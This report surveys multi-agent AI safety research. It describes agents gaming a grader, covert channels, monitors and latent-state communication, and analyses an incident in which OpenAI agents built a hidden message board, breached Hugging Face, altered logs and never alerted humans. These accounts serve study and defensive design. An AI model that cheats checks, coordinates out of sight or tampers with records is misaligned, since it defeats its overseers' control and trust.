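In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark summarises the Google DeepMind paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. One hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system published it in the library.

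According to Clark, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. The exploit spread first through the library and later also through private messages.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, five of them after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm, and 62 never noticed what was happening. Accepted problems left the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems to cheaters while they were still working on real proofs. Some agents also saw that other cheats had been accepted and took this as a sign that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. This fits Vaid's finding that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission.

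The library was effectively a hub run by a program, since it collected every accepted proof and showed it to everyone. It had no second check on proofs and no way for agents to remove a false one. Agents who objected could file reports, but nobody monitored the reports as they came in. Holding each proof back for an independent check would have stopped the exploit from spreading through the library, though agents could still have described it in private messages. This was one run with one arrangement of channels, so it cannot show whether another network shape would have done better.

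### Harmful requests from a user

In the cases so far, the user wanted honest work and the agents did not provide it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the user asks for something harmful and the agents should refuse. It uses BrowserART's 100 harmful tasks on websites (fraud, for example), RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 harmful desktop tasks from OS-Harm. The user could only type a request, not tamper with the agents.

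Hagag and colleagues gave the tasks to a single agent and to groups of four specialists arranged in a star, a chain or a mesh. The star also had an orchestrator. They measured success on harmless tasks too, because a system that fails at everything would look safe. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, their main model.

| Arrangement | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmless web tasks completed | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmless code tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed |
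|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous arrangement for web tasks but the least dangerous of the three groups for coding tasks. The mesh completed the fewest harmful web tasks, but it also did worst on harmless ones. The desktop results deserve little weight because the four percentages represent only 2, 4, 7 and 6 tasks, and GPT-4o failed nearly all of the harmless desktop tasks in every arrangement.

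Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the danger to how a group divides a task. In their star network, each specialist could perform one type of action, such as clicking or filling in a field. Specialists started each instruction with an empty context, so they saw neither the user's request nor the other specialists' work. An orchestrator carrying out a fraudulent request might tell one specialist to fill in a text box and another to press a button, and neither instruction looks harmful on its own.

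The stage at which agents refused supports this explanation. On the web tasks, the orchestrator refused 45 of 100 harmful requests during planning, and the specialists refused only 2 of the remaining 55. On the code tasks, the orchestrator let about 74% of requests through, but the specialists refused about 43% of those. A specialist can tell more about a request's purpose from an instruction to write part of a malicious program than from an instruction to click.

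But hidden information can't be the whole explanation. The orchestrator saw the full request and still refused much less often than the single agent, which refused 75 of 100 requests at the planning stage. Managing a team of specialists seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to consider whether the task was acceptable. Hagag and colleagues describe this as a gap in responsibility, in which no agent assesses the whole task for safety.

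The chain had a similar problem with code. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in that order. They refused only 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a malicious request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. In the mesh, every agent was responsible for the full task and could see its goal, which may explain the high refusal rate on the web tasks.

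### Letting the hub judge the whole task

The star may have failed because it split the work too finely. Hagag and colleagues also tested stars in which an orchestrator passed its plan to one executor that could perform every type of action. On the web tasks, GPT-4o refused 90% to 94% of harmful requests during planning and completed 5%, half the single agent's rate. When the orchestrator stayed involved after each action, GPT-4o completed 3% of harmful requests. These versions succeeded on 83% to 93% of harmless tasks.

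The design worked less well for code, where the same three stars completed between 14.4% and 25.0% of harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for the single agent. A hub that sees the whole request has enough information to refuse it, but can still misjudge it.

Another possible remedy is to give the specialists more context. Hagag and colleagues showed every agent in the star the full history of the group's actions and reasoning. The completion rate for harmful tasks barely changed on the web (31% to 33%) and rose for code (17.5% to 23.8%). In the mesh, the same change reduced the rate for code from 20.6% to 15.0%. Extra context can help an agent recognise a harmful purpose, but it can also help the group complete the task. An explicit safety check on the whole task might work better, but the study did not test one.

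The model made more difference than the network. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful web tasks and 1.2% of harmful code tasks in any arrangement. On the desktop tasks, its completion rate ranged from 6.8% to 15.9%, with a single agent at 11.4%. The ranking of the shapes also varied among weaker models. With Qwen3-VL, the star was the worst on web tasks, at 37% compared with about 20% for the chain and mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh and star were about equal, at 36% and 35%. Developers who use a strong model for every role have less reason to worry about the shape, but those who save money by using weaker models as workers should test the whole group.

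### How private data travels

Leaks depend mainly on how far the data has to travel. Liu and colleagues gave one agent a private document containing invented personal details, such as names, dates and identification numbers. A second agent tried to obtain these details by asking questions that seemed helpful, while the others worked on a shared task. After up to ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of the details appeared in the attacker's final message or could be inferred from it.

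The tests covered six shapes, with groups of four, five and six agents. Each agent is linked to two neighbours in a circle, and to every other agent in the "complete" network (a full mesh). The table shows the average percentage of details that leaked in groups of six.

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
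| Star-ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The two models with the most leaks overall leaked the most in the complete network and the least in the chain. This pattern is much weaker for the GPT models, whose leakage often differs less between networks than between repeated runs. GPT-4o-mini leaked the most in the tree.

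Distance explains most of the pattern. When the agent with the document was at one end of a six-agent chain running Llama, its immediate neighbour obtained 21.8% of the details, and the agents further along obtained 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%, in that order. A detail travels down the chain only if each agent in between repeats it, and any of them may leave it out.

In a star, leakage depends on which agent is the hub. With Llama, 30.8% of the details leaked when the hub held the document, 26.0% when the hub was the attacker, and 12.8% when the document holder and the attacker were both leaves. Linking these two leaves directly, as in the star-ring, raised leakage to 25.3%.

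The averages in the table make the star look worse than it would usually be. They weight the three placements equally, and in two of the three the hub is either the attacker or the holder of the document. If the two roles were assigned at random in a group of six agents, the hub would have one of them only a third of the time. Reweighting the Llama results accordingly gives about 18% for the star and 22% for the star-ring, while the complete network stays at 25%.

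If a developer controls the hub, and the hub is trustworthy and holds no private data, only the leaf-to-leaf leak rate matters. That rate is about half the rate in the complete network. However, the hub in these experiments was an agent that left things out because it wrote its own messages. A program that forwarded every message word for word would lose this advantage unless it also filtered private data.

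Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, so a monitor that needs several rounds to recognise an attacker would act too late to stop most of it. Dates, times and places leaked most often, while identifiers such as social security and credit card numbers almost never did. A filter that checks only for such numbers would miss most of what leaked.

### Monitors that use the message graph

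A monitor can look for suspicious patterns across the network as well as in individual messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that runs after each round of discussion. It converts each agent's statements and the messages on each link into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system cuts the outgoing links of agents it flags, so they can still receive messages but can't send them to other agents.

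Wang and colleagues tested the G-Safeguard monitor on groups in which some agents argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions. With DeepSeek-V3, about a quarter of the agents gave wrong answers at the start. After three rounds without protection, the share rose to 55% in a chain, 63% in a tree and 74% in a star. With G-Safeguard, it was between 29% and 31% in all three. The monitor therefore helped most in the star, where errors had spread furthest without it.

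G-Safeguard also worked in groups much larger than those it was trained on. In a network of 65 agents, it reduced the share of compromised agents after three rounds from 51% to 12%. But when attackers used malicious tool instructions against groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of compromised agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in every shape tested. Cutting links can also be harmful in itself. If the monitor flags the hub of a star, cutting the hub's outgoing links stops all communication between the workers.

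Zhou and colleagues' system, INFA-GUARD, distinguishes the original attackers from infected agents, which started out honest but now repeat the attackers' claims. Blocking only the attackers lets the infected agents keep spreading those claims. INFA-GUARD replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent it classifies as honest and uses a language model to correct the infected agents' messages. This preserves the network's shape, which is useful when the flagged agent is a hub.

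Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems in random networks running GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of agents compromised after three rounds.

| Type of attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments on common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Malicious tool instructions | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

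Both systems need to observe some conversation before they can act, so neither prevents the first agents from being compromised. Both also learned from labelled examples of attacks, so they may do worse against unfamiliar ones.

Spontaneous cheating could be a particular problem for INFA-GUARD, which dismisses a suspected infection as a false alarm if none of the agent's neighbours is an attacker or infected. This rule makes sense for false claims that start with an attacker. But many of Vaid's agents cheated when no teammate had, and a monitor that applied the rule to them could overlook the first cheats, which are the most important to catch. The rule also fails if agents have a channel that is hidden from the monitor.

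*GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, doesn't need labelled examples of attacks. Its model learns the normal pattern of messages and connections over time, and the system removes the agent that departs from it most. This could backfire when almost every agent in a team has copied a cheat, because the unusual agent may then be the one that objects.

A cheat may influence an agent only within the conversation where the agent saw it, so removing the agent is not always necessary. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting an agent from its notes could therefore remove most of the effect while keeping much of its work, as long as the notes do not describe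 the cheat.

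## When agents communicate outside the permitted routes

Restricting a group's topology works only if the permitted links are the only links.

### Declared and real topology

The declared topology is the graph of channels that the builders set up for messages. The real topology also includes every resource through which one agent can affect what another reads, such as a shared folder, a database or a job queue. Let *W*(*u*) be the set of resources that agent *u* can write to, and *R*(*v*) the set that agent *v* can read. The real set of channels is

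*E*(real) = *E*(declared) ∪ {(*u*, *v*) : *W*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅}

Agent *u* has a channel to agent *v* whenever *u* can write something that *v* can read. Suppose two leaves of a star can both edit the project's folder. One can leave a file there for the other without going through the hub. If every agent in a group can read and write a single resource, the real topology is a full mesh. For 1,200 agents, that means 719,400 linked pairs, even if the declared topology has no links.

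The definition of "writing" has to include any effect that another agent can observe. For example, an agent that only downloads a file may leave a trace that other agents can see. Stored messages also connect agents that never run at the same time, so a map of the agents running now can miss some links.

Some shared resources are outside the developer's systems. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During cybersecurity tests, agents running Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A developer can't remove a public website or keep a complete log of it, but can restrict agents' access to it.

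### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, so there were no permitted routes between agents. But agents found a shared channel, used it as a message board and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6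 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck shared an interest in fooling the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Much of this effort was unnecessary, because the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

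Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some reasoned that their peers were already taking part. This resembles Vaid's finding that agents copy a teammate's cheat that has been accepted. However, as Anderson points out, agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat to find the board, so those that found it may have been easier to influence than a typical agent.

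METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it.

### How the group formed its own coordinators

Any agent on the board could message any other, but a few soon directed much of the work. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer divided the search for a general cheat into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while the newcomer was active. The recipients often delegated parts of their work in turn. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

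Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressing them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The results helped the rest of the group. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents became its main coordinators.

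The group also developed rules for approving and stopping actions, with mixed results. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted a message giving it permission and a six-minute deadline.

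Any agent on the board could post under another's name. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents published cryptographic keys and began signing their messages. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A managed hub can also verify identities and stop actions, but no person controlled either function on this board.

Stopping the coordinators might disrupt such a group. All 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, so it is unclear how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

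### What investigators could read afterwards

METR's investigators had unusually good access, including the agents' chains of thought. The table summarises their two main records.

| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 63,000 messages and 5,855 identified files | 1,366 of the files could not be decoded; some communication took place elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning | Nearly 10% of the agents' activity on the board is missing; at least 96 transcripts contain altered entries |

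The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 63,000 messages in about 175 hours, but the messages were full of coined names and shorthand, and the investigators found them hard to interpret without knowing what the agents were doing at the time. That information was in the transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time.

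They therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one of the studied agents submitted malicious code with a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

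GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. Using the same model to act and to check creates correlated errors, as Banu's calculation illustrates. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family because instances of one model may become misaligned together.

The choice of records also affected what the investigators found. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, when they had a much fuller set, the investigators first learned that agents had altered some transcripts. A review limited to the most suspicious records could miss evidence that the records were unreliable.

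METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators did not assess earlier message boards, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run tests on the internal model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions.

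### OpenAI's account

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had been leaving one another messages in a shared internal service since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

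On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI detected the activity that led to its investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response, and explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

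OpenAI believes the behaviour began with training for teamwork, in which its models learn to cooperate through an approved tool. Some apparently generalised this to improvised channels. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases became much more common. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training that makes agents better at cooperating can also make them more likely to get around a topology restriction.

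METR and OpenAI differ on whether agents managed to alter records. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all small and obvious tests, and could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither settles the question.

OpenAI also says its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, and its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate already knowing about the incident, so it is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

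### What the case shows about hubs

The incident is strong evidence against assuming that agents are isolated before testing whether they can reach one another. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents later escaped it through previously unknown flaws. But the first message board in May required no flaw, only access the agents already had. A test of whether agents can reach the internet would not reveal this kind of link.

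The agents had no approved channel for working together, so the incident did not test whether a monitored hub would have made them less likely to look for another channel. The shared service resembled a hub in that most of the unauthorised communication sent through it was in one place. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of it, and METR found only a small minority elsewhere. This made the later investigation much easier, but it did not prevent the attack, because nobody was monitoring the messages as they arrived.

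The conditions were also unusual, so the incident cannot show how often agents in ordinary products would create their own channels. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent, some agents had very large budgets, and the usual production safeguards were off. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

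### Designing for isolation

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to separate the parts of an agent system. They argue that designers should build boundaries into the system rather than rely on instructions in a prompt, and that one agent's message should not automatically control another agent. They also suggest that dividing up memory and limiting privileges may be more durable than filtering text alone, though this is their judgement of the literature, not a measured comparison.

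Least access means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. Agents can't communicate through a library that they can read but not change, as long as their reading leaves no trace that other agents can see. The same limits should apply to the services an agent uses, because the agent could use a service with wider access to get around its own restrictions. OpenAI now plans to prevent agents' workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

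Separate storage removes links that permission settings might fail to block. Dividing 1,200 agents among 120 stores, ten to a store, reduces the number of pairs that share storage from 719,400 to 5,400, and a message in one store can reach at most nine other agents. Agents can still exchange files through the hub when they need to. Developers should also clear storage between runs. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

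Records need to be outside the agents' control. Agents had administrator access to the shared service by July 19, and OpenAI copied the message board the next day. METR saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out. A log kept on a separate system that agents cannot change would be more reliable.

Keeping two independent records also lets investigators check one against the other. METR took 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely author for another six, which let it estimate how much of the activity it was missing.

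Developers can test for undeclared links between agents by giving one agent a random code and asking another to find it. If the second agent succeeds, the two are not isolated. A failed search is less conclusive, because a more capable or persistent agent might find a route that this one missed. Developers therefore need to repeat the test whenever the models, permissions or shared services change.

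## How agents exchange hidden states instead of text

Closing every undeclared link between agents lets an overseer collect all their messages, but the overseer may not be able to read them. If developers require plain language, they give up any speed and accuracy their agents would gain by exchanging hidden states instead.

### Why text is a narrow channel

A hidden state has far more raw capacity than a token, and the gap is wider in larger models. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much. A KV cache is larger still because it covers every layer. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, the cache holds 288 keys and 288 values for each token. Each is a list of 128 16-bit numbers, which makes about 1.2 million bits per token.

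*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what text can lose. A model solving a math problem wrote the digit 9 where the right digit was 6. It had also considered 6, but another agent reading the text would see only the 9.

A hidden state carries less useful information than its raw capacity suggests, because the model computes it from the tokens it has read, using fixed weights. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are at most 128,000⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token inputs, so a hidden state can carry at most about 8,500 bits about what the model has read. The weights also contain knowledge, but a receiver running on the same model already has it. Many of the raw bits in a hidden state are rounding detail or repeat one another, and the receiver may not be able to use the rest.

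Zou and colleagues calculate that latent reasoning in Qwen3-14B could be 471 times as efficient as text, assuming that models store concepts as directions in their hidden states. But in their experiments, it raised accuracy by only a few percent over text. A text message of about 3,900 tokens also has the same raw capacity as one 65,536-bit hidden state.

### Sending averaged embeddings or hidden states

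Pham and colleagues' method, CIPHER, keeps a model's uncertainty by averaging over tokens instead of choosing one. At each step, the agent produces

ē = Σ *pᵢeᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* and *eᵢ* is that token's embedding. The agent adds this average to its own input and continues. Other agents receive the whole series of averages at their input layer, as if it were a series of embedded words. The agents need to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

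Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER mainly on LLaMA2-70B, in debates where agents revised their answers after receiving each other's. CIPHER debates scored 0.5% to 5.0% higher than text debates on five reasoning tests. Three of the tests used only 200 questions each, which gives a typical score a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. A reader can translate a CIPHER message by replacing each average with the token with the nearest embedding, but this discards the extra information the averages were meant to preserve.

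Hidden states carry more of a model's intermediate work than text does. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat, in which one agent plans and another acts. As the planning agent writes a plan, the system saves the last layer's hidden state just before each token. A small trained network, called an adapter, rescales these states. The system then inserts them between two markers in the acting agent's input, in place of the plan's words.

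The acting agent has to learn to use these states. Du and colleagues trained it to respond differently to states from the right task than to states from another task, while staying close to what it would do after reading the written plan. The table shows its success rate on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment.

| Acting agent | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
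|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat, with hidden states | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Interlat, with the written plan instead | 47.3% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| Interlat, with no message | 44.0% | 62.2% | 58.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on written plans | 50.8% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

Hidden states beat text by 3 to 10 points within Interlat, but Interlat was designed for hidden states. Fine-tuning a model on written plans is a fairer test of text, and with the two larger models it scored almost as well as Interlat. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 38.4% to Interlat's 36.9%, although Interlat did slightly better on the hardest problems.

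In this version of Interlat, the planning agent still writes out its plan, so the method saves little time. In a second version, the agent feeds its hidden states back into itself and writes nothing. Du and colleagues compressed its message to as few as eight hidden states and still got competitive results, which made communication up to 24 times faster. This also suggests that much of the capacity of the longer messages was redundant.

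### Passing caches between copies of a model

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, consider a sender that has a document and a receiver that has a question about it. The sender reads the document once and writes nothing. KVComm then selects some of the sender's layers and sends only their caches. The score for each layer is

*S* = *αA* + (1 − *α*)*G*

*A* measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the document in that layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *G* is a bell-shaped curve that usually gives the most weight to layers near the middle of the model, where Shi and colleagues expect the most transferable knowledge. The constant *α* sets the relative weight of *A* and *G*. The receiver places the selected keys and values in front of its own in the same layers, so it can attend to the document without processing its text.

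KVComm works between copies of one model or versions fine-tuned from the same base. When it shared about 30% of the layers, it performed about as well as a single model that read both the document and the question, and used 2.5 to 6 times less computation. It also outperformed text messages by a wide margin on longer documents, but the sender in that comparison had to describe the document without knowing the question. In practice, agents could forward the question first, which would make text much more competitive.

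Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS sends the cache from every layer and adds reasoning that never becomes text. An agent reads its prompt and computes a final hidden state, *h*. The system converts this into a form that the model can accept as input by computing

*e* = *hWₐ*, where *Wₐ* ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺*W*ᵢₙ

*W*ᵢₙ is the matrix of input embeddings, *W*ₒᵤₜ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as nearly as possible. The model takes *e* as its next input and repeats the process, usually 40 to 80 times. The system then places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's. This requires no training, but the agents must run on the same model.

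Zou and colleagues report average accuracy gains over text agents of 2.8% in the chain layout and 4.6% in the hierarchical one, with agents running four times as fast or slightly faster. Across 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models in the chain layout, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.6 to +5.4 points and was zero or negative in six. Some of the apparent gains came from competitions with only 30 problems, where one extra correct solution adds 3.3 points.

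The speed advantage over text agents is clearer, but a single agent can be faster still. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Qwen3-14B took 3,729 seconds with text agents and 1,952 with LatentMAS. A single agent took 536 seconds but scored 83.7%, compared with 95.2% for LatentMAS. A developer who does not need several agents may therefore save more time by using one than by having several exchange hidden states instead of text.

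### Translating between different models

Two models represent the same text in different ways, so one cannot normally use the other's cache directly. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a network called a fuser to combine them. Both models read the same question, and the fuser changes the receiver's cache one layer at a time:

*C*fused(*n*) = *C*(*n*) + *Fₙ*[*C*(*n*), *S*(*g*(*n*))]

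*C*(*n*) is the receiver's cache at layer *n*, *S*(*g*(*n*)) is the sender's cache at the layer matched to layer *n*, and *Fₙ* is the fuser for layer *n*. The system matches layers by counting back from the last one in each model. Where the two tokenizers split text differently, it matches tokens by the characters they cover. Training adjusts the fuser to improve the receiver's answers and leaves the models' own weights fixed.

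The formula adds to the receiver's cache, so the receiver keeps what it computed from the question. When Fu and colleagues instead replaced the receiver's cache with a translated one, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was only 20.7%. Adding a fused cache raised it to 44.9%, and a switch that turns the addition on or off at each layer raised it to 48.0%.

In the main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B. The text baseline gave it a written analysis from the sender along with the question.

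| Sender | Average accuracy gain over text | Speed-up over text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.4 points | 3.5 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 points | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.1 points | 14.4 times |

Fu and colleagues summarise these results as a gain of about 3.1% to 5.4% and an average speed-up of 2.5 times, which is the average of the first two speed-ups. The third is much larger because the sender often did not follow its instructions and wrote at great length. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, which left the receiver little room to reason in writing.

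A harder task is to pass on information that the receiver has not seen. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first removes the position information from the sender's keys. A small network then translates each group of keys and values, and the system adds the position information back in the receiver's format. The networks are trained first to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then on actual tasks.

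Chen and colleagues ran six tests on each of six sender–receiver pairs of Qwen3 models. When only the sender had seen the input, their method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 cases. Transfer from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also beat text on three tests, but those tests came from the same datasets as the practice tasks, so performance may be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Other researchers are trying to connect model families. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) reports that translated caches, combined with compression, worked better than text summaries. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) covers transfers in both directions between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models. Its reimplementations of earlier methods, including Chen and colleagues', performed poorly in 15-round discussions. This may be because translation errors build up over repeated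 exchanges, which a single-message test would not reveal.

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) points out another problem: methods such as Cache-to-Cache need a separate trained translator for each pair of models. Connecting ten models to each other in both directions would take 90 translators. The paper proposes a method that needs no training. Text needs no translators because every language model can already read it.

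Replacing a model can break a latent connection. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Interlat's connection for one pair of small models, then replaced only the sender. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MATH fell from 12.0% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% the receiver scored with no message. Accuracy on ALFWorld fell from 23.6% to zero.

Zhu and colleagues propose connecting every agent to a fixed third model, called the bridge. Each agent's model needs one connection for sending and one for receiving, so ten models need 20 connections. Replacing a model requires new connections only for that model. Average accuracy was only 14.8% on MATH and 27.3% on ALFWorld, which is far too low for useful work.

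LatBridge also has a faster mode that builds the receiver's input from the bridge's own task prompt. Average accuracy was at least as high in this mode, so it is unclear how much the receiver needed from the original sender.

### What the receiver actually uses

A latent message can improve a receiver's answers even if the receiver doesn't use its contents, because the message also adds computation and changes the state from which the receiver starts its answer. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving receivers in LatentMAS the cache from a different example. If the receivers were using the contents, their accuracy should have fallen.

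The experiments used standard tests, which the receiver could solve alone, and a new test in which only the sender knew the necessary facts. These facts were random pairings of made-up names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Right cache | Another example's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts | 100% | 11.1% |
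| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 75.2% | 74.8% |

The cache clearly can carry information. On the private facts, the wrong cache pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, because receivers often followed the wrong facts. But on the standard tests, which example the cache came from made almost no difference. Gains on such tests are therefore weak evidence that agents are sharing useful thoughts.

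Text could also carry the private facts. When Cheng and colleagues copied them into the receiver's prompt to check that the questions were answerable, Qwen3-8B again scored 100%. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored over 99% with the copied text but only about 85% with the cache, so a latent message can lose information that quoting the facts would preserve.

Results also varied between systems. In the same test, a version of KVComm that sent 11 of 36 layers scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache showed no detectable transfer of private facts. This limits what the method can replace, but it does not refute the developers' reported gains, because they designed it for models that read the same input.

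*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compared LatentMAS messages with no message, using small samples of 60 and 40 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-4B gained 15.0 points from the right message and 8.3 from a message about a different problem. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points. Much of the gain must have another cause than the message containing the solution, because a message about a different problem is unlikely to contain it.

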